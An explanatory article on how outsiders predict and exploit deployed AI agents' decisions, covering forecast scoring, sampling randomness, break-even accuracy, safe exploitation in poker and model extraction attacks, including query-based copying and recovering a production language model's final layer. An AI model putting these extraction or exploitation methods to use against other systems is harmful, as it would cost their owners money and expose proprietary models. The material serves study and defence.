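# How accurately outsiders can predict a deployed AI system's choices, and when that lets them exploit it

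## What does it mean to predict an AI system's choices?

Predicting an AI system's choices means forecasting, from outside the organisation that runs it, what the system will do in a particular situation, such as whether it will accept an offer, which product it will pick or what move it will play. This has become a practical question because companies and individuals now let AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf, usually built around a large language model) buy, negotiate and trade for them. Researchers in computer security, machine learning, game theory and finance have studied it, but they do not always mean the same thing by a good prediction.

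Suppose a firm sends an AI agent to buy a used machine and gives it a private ceiling of $6,000. The seller would accept $5,000 but is considering asking for $5,800. If the seller can predict that the agent will accept $5,800, the firm pays $800 more than it had to. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, study encounters of this kind, in which neither side can see the other's language model, instructions or fallback rules. They ask a forecaster to predict whether the other side's agent will accept the current offer and, if it won't, what it will propose instead.

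The firm's agent is the *target*, the deployed AI system whose choices an outsider tries to predict. The seller is an *adversarial predictor*, an outsider who forecasts those choices to gain at the owner's expense. This can be entirely legal, and is much like what a salesman does when he sizes up a customer.

### How an agent reaches a choice

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, and at a temperature of zero the software always picks the most likely token. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. So the agent's "yes" to $5,800 comes at the end of a long series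 of draws, and an early draw can change the probabilities for all the later ones.

A model's context is the text it reads, such as the owner's instructions, the conversation so far, notes from earlier deals, and the result of a price lookup. The *scaffold* is the set of prompts, tools, memory and fixed rules that make a model into an agent. It determines what enters the context and can override the model's output. For example, a line of code that rejects any price above $6,000 applies no matter what the model writes.

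Shapira and colleagues drew their test population from a student competition in which 34 teams had to build agents on the same small family of Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. The teams produced 91 agents, counting revised versions separately, which differed in prompts, control logic and fallback rules. A seller who knew only the model family could not have told these agents apart.

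### What the outsider has to work with

How well anyone can predict the buying agent depends first on what they can see of it. From least to most:

| What the outsider has | In the buying case | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past behaviour | Transcripts of the agent's earlier negotiations | Its reaction to anything new |
| Query access to the agent | The chance to send trial offers and read the replies | The workings behind the replies |
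| The same underlying model | An account with the company that sells the model | The prompt, memory and rules around it |
| The agent's prompt | The owner's written instructions, perhaps leaked | Memory, tool results, rules in code |
| The weights | The numbers inside the model that fix its probabilities | Any unseen scaffold, and the random draws |

The ranking is rough. For example, anyone can download an open model's weights and still not know what prompt a particular firm uses with it. Security researchers use coarser labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it, white-box if the attacker knows everything about it, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between.

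*Query access*, the ability to send inputs and see outputs without seeing code or weights, also has several levels. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists them for image classifiers. The system may return only its top answer, its top answer with a confidence score, scores for several answers, scores for all answers, or the raw numbers from which it computes the scores. A seller dealing with a buying agent usually has the lowest level of access and sees only a yes, a no or a counter-offer.

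Records of how an agent behaved in one setting aren't always enough to predict its choices in another, however many records the observer has. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this even for an agent that understands the setting it has worked in, always takes the option it believes best, and leaves a full record of its decisions and their results. In the paper's example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. It then meets patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and only two had that blood pressure naturally, so the record doesn't show how the other three would respond at that level. In one model of the world that fits every past observation, the first treatment succeeds for four kinds of patient and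 the second for one. In another that fits equally well, the second treatment succeeds for four kinds and the first for two. An observer who doesn't know which model the agent has learned can't tell which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one option with certainty, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Options are easier to rule out when the new circumstance was already common in the record. The theorem limits what an observer can deduce, but a seller doesn't need certainty, and the theorem doesn't establish how often an educated guess about the buying agent would be right.

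An outsider with more than records can use a *surrogate*, a model that stands in for the target, to forecast the target's choices or rehearse an attack on it. The outsider can get one quickly by renting the same underlying model and guessing the target's prompt. A more laborious method is *model extraction*, which builds a copy of a model, or recovers part of it, from its answers to queries. Extraction often relies on *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another.

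### Ability, fidelity and profit

A "copy" of an AI system can mean one that is as capable as the original or one that makes the same choices. Two models that each answer 80% of a test correctly are equally capable, but if their mistakes fall on different questions, they agree on only 60% of the test. Jagielski and colleagues base their account of extraction, or copying a model, on this difference. They call the match in choices *fidelity* and point out that it conflicts with accuracy whenever the original is imperfect, because a faithful copy has to repeat the original's errors. The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy and the original give the same output for every possible input.

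A surrogate's bargaining ability matters little to the seller, who needs it to reproduce the habits of the firm's agent, including the bad ones. A surrogate that bargains as well as the agent, and pays the same prices on average, may still reject a price of $5,800 that the agent would have accepted.

Predicting an agent accurately doesn't guarantee a profit. A seller may predict perfectly that the agent will refuse anything above a competitor's price, and still be unable to charge more. Even a poor forecast is worth acting on if a refused offer loses the seller only a minute and the seller can then offer $5,000. If the agent breaks off talks after one overpriced offer, the seller needs a much better forecast. The *break-even accuracy* is the share of correct predictions above which acting on them is profitable, and it depends on the stakes as well as on the target. Shapira and colleagues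 measure how well their method forecasts replies and offers, but not how much money a bargainer would make with the forecasts.

### How to score a forecast

Accuracy, the share of forecasts that come true, is misleading whenever one outcome is common. If an agent turns down 90 offers out of 100, a forecaster who says "no" every time will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the individual offers. Accuracy should therefore be compared with the base rate, which is the score anyone could get by always naming the most common outcome.

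Agreement between a copy and its original should also be compared with the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the copier the original's exact training set, and the copies still matched the original on only about 93% of test images, because training involves chance. The models classified about 90% of the images correctly, so two of them would agree on roughly 81% even if their mistakes were unrelated, and only agreement above that level is evidence of copying.

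Many studies report *AUC* instead. This is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher score to a randomly chosen offer that the agent accepted than to a randomly chosen offer that it refused, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because each comparison pairs an accepted offer with a refused one, AUC does not depend on how common acceptance is, which makes it useful for comparing forecasters across different agents. It can differ greatly from the share of forecasts that are correct.

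AUC measures only how well forecasts rank accepted offers above refused ones. Suppose an agent accepts ten of 100 offers, and a forecaster gives each accepted offer a 65% chance of acceptance and each refused one 55%. The forecaster has a perfect AUC of 1, but a cut-off of 50% would predict that the agent accepts all 100 offers, which is wrong for 90 of them. Moving the cut-off to 60% fixes this, but no cut-off can make up for a middling AUC. Shapira and colleagues reach an AUC of 0.831 when forecasting whether an agent will accept an offer in a bargaining game, with sixteen earlier games to learn from. If, for illustration, the scores for accepted and refused offers form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 allows an accuracy of about 75% at best when acceptances and refusals are equally common. If the agent refuses nine offers in ten, the best cut-off is about 91% accurate, one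 percentage point better than always predicting refusal.

A seller weighing $800 against the risk of losing the sale needs an accurate probability. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the agent should accept about 80% of the offers they give an 80% chance. But if the agent accepts one offer in ten, a forecaster who gives every offer a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and still can't tell which ones it will accept. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and failure to distinguish between offers. It averages the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it fails.

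In practice, too, forecasts can improve on one of these qualities without improving on the other. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 15 models to rate their own chance of having succeeded at a task. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, the newer models were better calibrated than the old ones but no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the latest were worse. Here the agents were forecasting their own success, but the same formulas apply to an outsider's forecasts.

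### The limit that randomness sets

If an agent's choice is partly random, even a perfect forecaster will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that in a given situation an agent picks A 90% of the time and B the other 10%. The best strategy is to predict A every time, which gives 90% accuracy, and nobody can do better without knowing how the random draw will turn out.

An outsider with an identical copy of the agent, including its weights, prompt and context, could run the copy once and predict that the target will make the same choice. If the agent picks A 90% of the time and B 10%, both pick A in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both pick B in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the prediction is right 82% of the time. Always predicting A would be right 90% of the time, because relying on a single run means predicting B a tenth of the time. The outsider can do better by running the copy repeatedly and predicting its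 most frequent choice. The majority of three runs is right about 88% of the time, and accuracy approaches 90% with more runs.

If an agent choosing between two options picks A with probability p, the best forecast is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and a single run of a perfect copy agrees with the agent with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fidelity figures for a surrogate therefore mean little unless we know how often two runs of the target agree. A surrogate that matches the target 80% of the time does nearly as well as a perfect copy if two runs of the target agree 82% of the time, but much worse if they agree 99% of the time.

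An owner might try to remove the chance by setting the temperature to zero, but on ordinary servers the same input can still produce different outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B, answered the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The answers varied because the server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many requests other people are sending. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and the order changes the rounding errors. After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers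 were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

Small differences like these can add up over a long task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-32B was run on the same test ten times at temperature zero, the share of tasks it solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Many reasoning models also offer no temperature setting.

A seller cares more about what an AI agent does than how it words it. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the two separately by running six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, at the usual temperature of 1. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. The sequence of tools an agent used, such as searching contacts and then creating a calendar entry, was much more consistent, with an average similarity between runs of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details the agent filled in for each tool scored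 0.69, and only 0.52 on deliberately vague requests. Some of that variation was harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. But in a purchase the price is one of those details, so the behaviour the seller most wants to predict may be less consistent than the sequence of tools.

These were models from 2024 and 2025. Rabanser and colleagues, whose 15 models run up to mid-2026, still found that agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on it. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it does each half the time. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, which is equivalent to the 82% agreement in the example but on a different scale. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, and sometimes less. The researchers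 suggest that a more capable model has more ways to do a task, so two runs can differ in more ways.

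## How accurate must a prediction be before it pays?

The break-even accuracy follows from three amounts. Let G be what the outsider gains by acting on a correct prediction, L what they lose by acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of each attempt. Both G and L are differences from what the outsider would have earned without any prediction. If a share *a* of the predictions they act on come true, the average profit per attempt is

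*a*G − (1 − *a*)L − c

This is positive when *a* is greater than (L + c)/(G + L), so that fraction is the break-even accuracy.

The seller of the used machine can get $5,000 from the firm's agent and is considering asking for $5,800, so G is $800. If the agent walks away from overpriced offers and the only other buyer is a dealer who pays $3,400, L is $1,600. The seller then has to be right more than 1,600/2,400, or two-thirds, of the time. If studying the agent costs $60 a deal, that rises to 69%. But if the agent refuses overpriced offers and keeps negotiating, L is zero, and the seller needs to be right only 7.5% of the time to cover the $60.

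The formula includes only the predictions that the outsider acts on. The seller asks for $5,800 only after predicting a yes, so the relevant accuracy is the share of predicted yeses that are correct. Correctly predicting refusals raises overall accuracy but earns the seller nothing extra.

Suppose the seller also spends $14,000 collecting transcripts and training a surrogate, on top of the $60 a deal. If the predictions are right 75% of the time, the average profit is $140 a deal and the seller recovers the $14,000 after 100 deals. At 70%, the average profit is only $20 and it takes 700 deals. The seller may never make that many deals with the same agent, and the owner may replace the agent's model first. Each deal brings either a gain of $740 or a loss of $1,660, so even at 75% accuracy the seller needs about 210 deals to be 95% confident that an average profit of $140 isn't luck.

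### The Adversarial Offer

A seller who sets the terms of a deal can choose the stakes, and therefore the break-even accuracy. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such a sale, called the Adversarial Offer. A buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to choose. If she correctly predicted which box the buyer takes, it is empty and she keeps the $1. If she was wrong, she collects $1 but gives away $3. So G is $1, L is $2 and the break-even accuracy is two thirds. A seller who is right 75% of the time earns an average of 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2 = $0.25 per sale.

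Under causal decision theory, probably the most popular account of rational choice among philosophers, the buyer should buy a box despite losing those 25 cents. According to the theory, people should judge an action only by what it would cause. The seller filled the boxes yesterday, so nothing the buyer does today can change their contents. The buyer should therefore estimate how likely each box is to hold money, and ignore the fact that choosing a box is itself a sign that the box is empty.

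Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted the first or the second box, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. The first box holds money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Because p₀, p₁ and p₂ sum to 1, these add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A box with a 50% chance of holding $3 is worth $1.50, so the buyer expects to make at least 50 cents on the better box. After paying, the buyer treats the choice as evidence, like any other fact, and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

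Under the rival view, evidential decision theory, the buyer takes this into account beforehand. Given that the buyer chooses a box, there is a 25% chance that it holds $3, so the box is worth 75 cents on average and the buyer should decline.

The two theories already disagreed about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects a person to take that box and leave another containing $1,000. Causal decision theorists take both boxes and usually get $1,000. They can reply that the predictor gave them worse options and that they chose the best one available. That defense is harder to make in the Adversarial Offer, where the buyer could have declined to buy and lost nothing.

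The seller can make money with less than 75% accuracy. A causal decision theorist will buy whenever the prize is above $2, and the seller profits whenever it is below 1/(1 − *a*) dollars, where *a* is her accuracy. At 55% accuracy the limit is $2.22, so she can offer $2.10 and earn about 5 cents a sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that any edge over a coin toss is enough. Most people are predictable enough to give an opponent such an edge in rock-paper-scissors, which has a similar structure. The paper mentions an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost, or about 62% of the rounds that weren't draws.

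A second version of the offer turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will present the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A buyer who knows that they will follow causal decision theory on Tuesday expects to lose $0.25 that day, so they pay the $0.20, even though they could have kept their money by refusing both offers.

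### Ways out for the buyer

The seller needs very little accuracy, and some buyers are completely predictable. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can run it and see what it does. This weakens the most obvious defence, which is that no one could predict the buyer well enough.

The buyer could instead choose a box by tossing a coin, an example of a mixed strategy, which is a rule for picking among actions with set probabilities. If the seller can't foresee how the coin lands, the buyer has at least an even chance of finding $3 and makes at least 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a buyer following causal decision theory never has a positive reason to use the coin. Under that theory, a coin toss is worth the average of the two boxes, which can't be more than the better one. A buyer who considers the boxes equal may just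 as well take the first in alphabetical order, which the seller can predict. The seller can also break the tie by adding a cent to one box.

In Arif Ahmed's thought experiment *Dicing with Death* (2014), a traveller must choose between Aleppo and Damascus. Death is waiting in the city he predicted the traveller would choose, and his prediction is almost certainly right. A merchant offers to sell the traveller a coin toss that Death can't predict, which would give the traveller an even chance of survival. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, the toss is worth 5 minus the merchant's fee. But the values that causal decision theory assigns to the two cities always add up to 10, so at least one city is worth 5 or more, and under that theory the traveller should not pay even the smallest fee.

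Lu's undergraduate dissertation, *On Dicing with Death*, defends this advice. Lu argues that it is unclear how a predictor could foresee everything except the coin, and that the case for paying looks weaker once this is explained. The objection has some force when the predictor is Death, but less when it is a seller who holds a copy of a program, because the copy would reproduce everything the program does except its response to a random number from outside.

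The seller may also penalise randomising. She can predict the decision to use a coin as well as any other, but if she responds by leaving both boxes empty, a buyer who suspects this will not buy at all. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let the seller watch the buyer and remove the money if she sees a coin toss. Tossing the coin now causes the buyer to lose about $1, so a causal decision theorist won't do it and faces the original offer again. Critics may find it unrealistic that the seller can see how the buyer decides, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that this is no stranger than being able to predict the decision.

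Some causal decision theorists also require an option to be ratifiable, meaning that it must still look best to someone who knows they are going to choose it. In the Adversarial Offer, neither buying a box nor declining is ratifiable. A buyer who knows they will take one box should expect the money to be in the other, and a buyer who knows they will take neither should expect money in both. Choosing a box by an unpredictable coin toss is ratifiable, and it makes money. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, no option is ratifiable.

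The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz responds to the version with the Monday offer in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He thinks the buyer should maximise expected utility using the beliefs held at the moment of choice, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer use those held before deliberation. On his view, the buyer should remain undecided between the two boxes and refusing. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, has no reason to pay the 20 cents, and does better than an evidential decision theorist who stays out. If she can foresee it, the problem has no stable solution. Schwarz finds it intuitively better to buy nothing in that case, though he accepts that someone who expects to buy a box anyway might reasonably pay to avoid doing so. His reply therefore relies, as the coin did, on the seller being unable to predict the buyer.

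Two other repairs don't rely on unpredictability. On Tuesday, a buyer could follow whatever plan they would have committed to on Monday. Buying nothing is a better plan than paying to opt out, so this avoids the certain loss, but it doesn't help a buyer who faces only the single offer. A buyer unsure what is in the boxes could instead consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the least favourable set. Each box then seems likely to be empty, so the buyer declines. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this one of the more promising changes, because the same rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The seller makes money only from a buyer who is both predictable and willing to take part, and refusing costs the buyer nothing.

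### Acting only on the best predictions

An owner can't conclude that their agent is safe just because outsiders' average accuracy is below break-even, since the average can hide a group of cases that are much easier to predict. With the same gain of $1 and loss of $2, the break-even accuracy is two thirds. Suppose an outsider is right 90% of the time on one fifth of cases and 52.5% of the time on the rest, which averages 60%. If they act every time, their average return is 0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $2 = −$0.20 per opportunity. If they act only on the easy fifth, they earn an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 each time they act, or $0.14 per opportunity across all cases.

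The outsider has to recognise the easy cases in advance. If the predictor reports 90% confidence on that fifth but is right only 65% of the time, each attempt loses 5 cents on average. Calibration therefore matters more for an adversarial predictor than average accuracy does. With calibrated probabilities, the outsider can act whenever the probability for a case is above the break-even accuracy.

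The rule can make a forecaster profitable when it would otherwise lose money. Consider again a forecaster with an AUC of 0.83, bell-shaped scores and an agent that refuses nine offers in ten. At the cut-off with the highest overall accuracy, only about 64% of the predicted acceptances are correct, so the seller who needs two thirds would lose money. If they ask for $5,800 only when the chance of acceptance is at least two thirds, about 77% of those offers succeed and the seller makes a profit. However, they would act on fewer than one offer in 100. Being selective makes each attempt more profitable, but the seller then needs more encounters to recover the cost of the predictor.

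### When the model is wrong

In these examples a wrong prediction costs a fixed amount. The loss can be much larger if the other side notices the outsider's strategy and exploits it. A buying agent could place a few small orders at inflated prices, wait for the seller to stock up in expectation of more, and then offer only a clearance price.

Researchers have measured this danger mostly in two-player poker, a zero-sum game, where one player's winnings are the other's losses. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Following an equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a player at least a fixed average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a particular opponent. It usually departs from equilibrium, which gives it some *exploitability*, the extra amount an opponent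 can earn against it compared with what they could earn against an equilibrium player.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, built models of seven poker programs by counting their actions, typically over 5 million hands each, and computed a best response to each model. They then played every response against all seven programs and an eighth that approximates equilibrium play. The best responses did very well against their intended opponents and usually badly against the others. The equilibrium player comfortably beat one weak program, A60, yet A60 beat every best response except the one computed against it.

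Their alternative, the restricted Nash response, assumes that the model is only partly right. It solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play anything. At p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. The researchers proved that no strategy earns more against the model than the solution does without also being more exploitable. They chose p so that exploitability was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table gives results for four of the seven programs in the same unit. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

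| Program modelled | Equilibrium play earns | Best response earns | Restricted response earns | Best response, worst result against another program | Restricted response, worst result against another program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −231 | −23 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −701 | −45 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −557 | −29 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −109 | −24 |

These results give a break-even accuracy for a whole model of an opponent rather than for a single prediction. Suppose a player believes the opponent is PsOpti4, but the opponent might be A80. The best response earns 101 more than equilibrium play if the belief is right and 272 less if it is wrong, so the player should be at least 73% sure before using it. The restricted response earns 49 more if right and 32 less if wrong, so 40% is enough. The best response is better than the restricted one only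 if the player is at least 82% sure.

A model can also go out of date. The programs S1399 and S1239 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 per hand against S1239, about 30% less than the 106 won by the best response to S1239. With restricted responses the difference was only 6. Johanson and colleagues also tested an adaptive player that chose among four ready-made responses during play. Against two programs that none of the responses had been built for, it won more than the equilibrium player when it used restricted responses, but did poorly when it used best responses.

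The guarantee behind the restricted response holds only if the model describes the opponent accurately, and a model built from limited data often doesn't. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) tested this on an overly aggressive program that even a perfect counter-strategy could beat by only 28 thousandths of a bet per game. With fewer than about 100,000 observed games, putting more trust in the model made the restricted response easier to exploit and less profitable than equilibrium play, because it had learned to beat the model's errors. Even a million games of the program playing against itself didn't help, because they contained no examples of the situations it avoided. The model had to be built from games against a probing opponent that never folded and so forced the program into unusual positions. A seller with only transcripts of ordinary deals may have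 the same difficulty.

Their solution, the data-biased response, replaces the single p with a separate level of trust for each decision point. In one version, trust starts at zero, rises with each observation of that decision point, and reaches its maximum after ten. Where trust is zero, the method assumes the worst possible opponent. A single strategy can therefore act selectively, departing from safe play only where the evidence supports it. The data-biased response did well with any amount of data, although 100 or 1,000 games added very little to its winnings, and it could make some use of the program's games against itself. A version that fully trusted the model after a single observation was still fitted to the model's errors.

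### Exploiting an opponent safely

Restricted and data-biased responses limit the exploiter's risk but don't remove it. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, argued that a player cannot exploit an opponent without becoming exploitable too. An opponent can play badly on purpose, wait for the player to adapt, and then punish the adaptation. Even risking only past winnings can be unsafe. Suppose a player is $50 ahead after 50 rounds and risks $1 in each of the next 50. The opponent may have been playing an equilibrium strategy, and the $50 may be luck. If so, the player gives up a guaranteed expected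 payoff because of winnings that were not evidence of a weakness in the opponent.

The two researchers later found that the claim was too strong. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes their result that a player can stay safe over repeated games by adjusting the limit on possible losses as play goes on. The limit must depend on how much the opponent's mistakes give away on average, not on gains from luck. If an opponent folds an unbeatable hand, they give up winnings whatever cards are dealt, and the exploiter can safely risk that much. In rock-paper-scissors the limit never rises above zero, because a player who picks at random breaks even on average against any opponent. These methods have so far worked in small games with known equilibria. Jeary and Turrini extend them to players who have only an approximate equilibrium, by guaranteeing the worst-case result of that strategy instead of the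 value of the game.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program that checks every strategy against a fixed limit on losses. The program counts the opponent's actions and treats a habit as real only when it is statistically clearly distinct from equilibrium play. It then computes a restricted response. Before using the response, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and discards it if that amount exceeds the limit. A mistake in the model can therefore reduce the program's gains, but can't push its expected loss over the limit.

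The method was tested in Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. Given a perfect model of one opponent that called too often, the solver produced a response at p = 0.5 that captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. When the program had to learn about its opponents during play, it earned an average of 0.209 chips a hand against 24 opponents, compared with 1.169 for a player who knew their strategies exactly. A player using the same model but choosing at random between a best response and equilibrium play earned slightly more, 0.227, but a perfect opponent could have taken 2.04 chips a hand from it.

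One test opponent played badly at first, then exploited what the program had learned. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) instead trains a poker player to exploit many types of opponent. The player made large gains against flawed hand-written strategies and stayed competitive against equilibrium play, but these results don't establish a limit on how much a new opponent could win from it.

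The caution makes the program slow to exploit opponents. In Li and Huang's experiments, confirming that an opponent took an action 28% of the time instead of the expected 10% required about 1,000 observations of the relevant situation, and an 800-hand match provided only tens. Of 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and widely spread, the program exploited one in matches of 800 hands, five in 2,400 and seven in 5,000. Rare mistakes were hard to exploit even when they were large. In a bigger version of the game, three opponents had weaknesses worth at least 1.3 chips a hand, but the program earned nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation where they went wrong rarely came up.

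These guarantees are for zero-sum games, and a sale isn't one, because both sides lose if a worthwhile deal falls through. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, propose a method for games where the players' interests partly coincide. The player states how confident they are in a prediction and how much risk they will accept if it is wrong, and the method computes a response within those limits. If the machine seller asks for $5,800, the worst outcome is having to sell to the dealer for $3,400. A seller who can't afford that should ask for $5,000, even when the forecast favours the higher price.

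## How closely can a copy trained on queries match the original's decisions?

One way to predict a system's choices is to build a copy of it from its answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: choosing inputs to send to the system, recording its answers, and training a copy to give the same answers. Anyone who wants to use the copy for prediction also has to send new inputs to both models and count how often they agree, because a copy can match the answers it trained on by memorising them.

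In the survey's notation, the target M gives answers M(x₁), …, M(x_N) to N inputs. Training adjusts the surrogate M′ to minimize the sum of L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)) over those inputs, where L measures the difference between two answers. The formula doesn't include the correct answers, so training pushes the surrogate towards the target's mistakes too.

How closely a copy matches the original depends as much on the choice of queries as on the training. A seller who sends a buying agent trial offers of $1,000 and $50,000 for a used machine learns nothing, because any buyer would accept the first and refuse the second. The informative offers are those near the highest price the agent will accept.

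### Solving a simple model exactly

Suppose the firm's agent is only a short formula that scores each offer by adding a constant, the price (in thousands of dollars) times one weight, and the delivery time (in weeks) times another. The formula has three unknown numbers, so three answers are enough to find them. An offer of $5,000 with delivery in one week scores 62, $6,000 in one week scores 50, and $5,000 in two weeks scores 59. Each extra $1,000 therefore lowers the score by 12 points and each extra week lowers it by 3, so the constant must be 125. The seller now has an exact copy of the formula, which gives the right score for any offer, including those nobody has made. If the agent accepts any score of 50 or more, the seller knows that it will pay up to $6,000 for delivery in one week and $5,500 for delivery in three.

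If the agent replies only yes or no, the seller needs 22 answers instead of three to work out the same formula. By repeatedly halving the range, the seller can find a price limit between $5,000 and $7,000 to within a dollar in 11 offers. Another 11 offers at a different delivery time give a second limit, and the two limits determine all the others.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this kind of algebra on commercial services run by Amazon and BigML. One target was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum z of the inputs into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The service reported p, and z = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each query gave one linear equation. A yes-or-no model with d inputs has d weights and a constant, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them. A model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits had 64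 inputs, and therefore 65 unknowns for each of the ten digits, or 650 in total. The researchers copied it with 650 queries in just over a minute.

Neural networks are harder to copy because their output isn't a single weighted sum, but Jagielski and colleagues showed that the weights of small ones can still be recovered. Many networks use units that output zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, so the network's output consists of flat pieces joined at creases. An outsider can work out the weights from the positions of the creases. With around a million queries, the team recovered networks of up to about 100,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that agreed with the originals on practically every test image. For large image classifiers they had to train a surrogate instead, and its agreement with the original was not close to perfect. Cryptographers have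 since extended the exact method to deeper networks and to models that return only their top answer, but these networks are still tiny compared with a language model.

Language models have billions of parameters or more, and usually return text drawn partly at random instead of exact numbers. A yes or no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. So 600 scores contain at most about 2,000 bits, while a billion parameters at 16 bits each contain 16 billion. Zhao and colleagues consider complete recovery of such models impractical.

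Outsiders can copy a good deal of a model's behaviour because they can start from a pre-trained model. Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street*, copied question-answering and text-classification models built on Google's BERT for a few hundred dollars, even when many of their queries were random strings of words. Their copies were also built on a pre-trained language model, so they could already process language and only had to learn from the queries what the target did with it.

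### Recovering one layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered part of several commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model's last step is to multiply an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. If the internal list has 2,048 entries and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the 50,000 scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. An outsider who collects more than 2,048 complete sets of scores can therefore work out the length of the internal list. The outsider can also use these scores to recover the matrix itself, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

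Extracting this layer cost less than $20 for each of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. The researchers estimated that extracting the same layer from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. They could reconstruct the scores because the companies' interfaces returned some token probabilities and let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of the attack.

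Zhao and colleagues overstate this work by listing it among methods that copy a model's general behaviour. The researchers obtained an exact copy of the last layer of models related to GPT-3.5. That layer converts the result of the model's computation into words, and knowing it doesn't help an outsider calculate what the result will be for a new offer, so the researchers couldn't have used it to predict a model's purchases.

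### Copying style and copying ability

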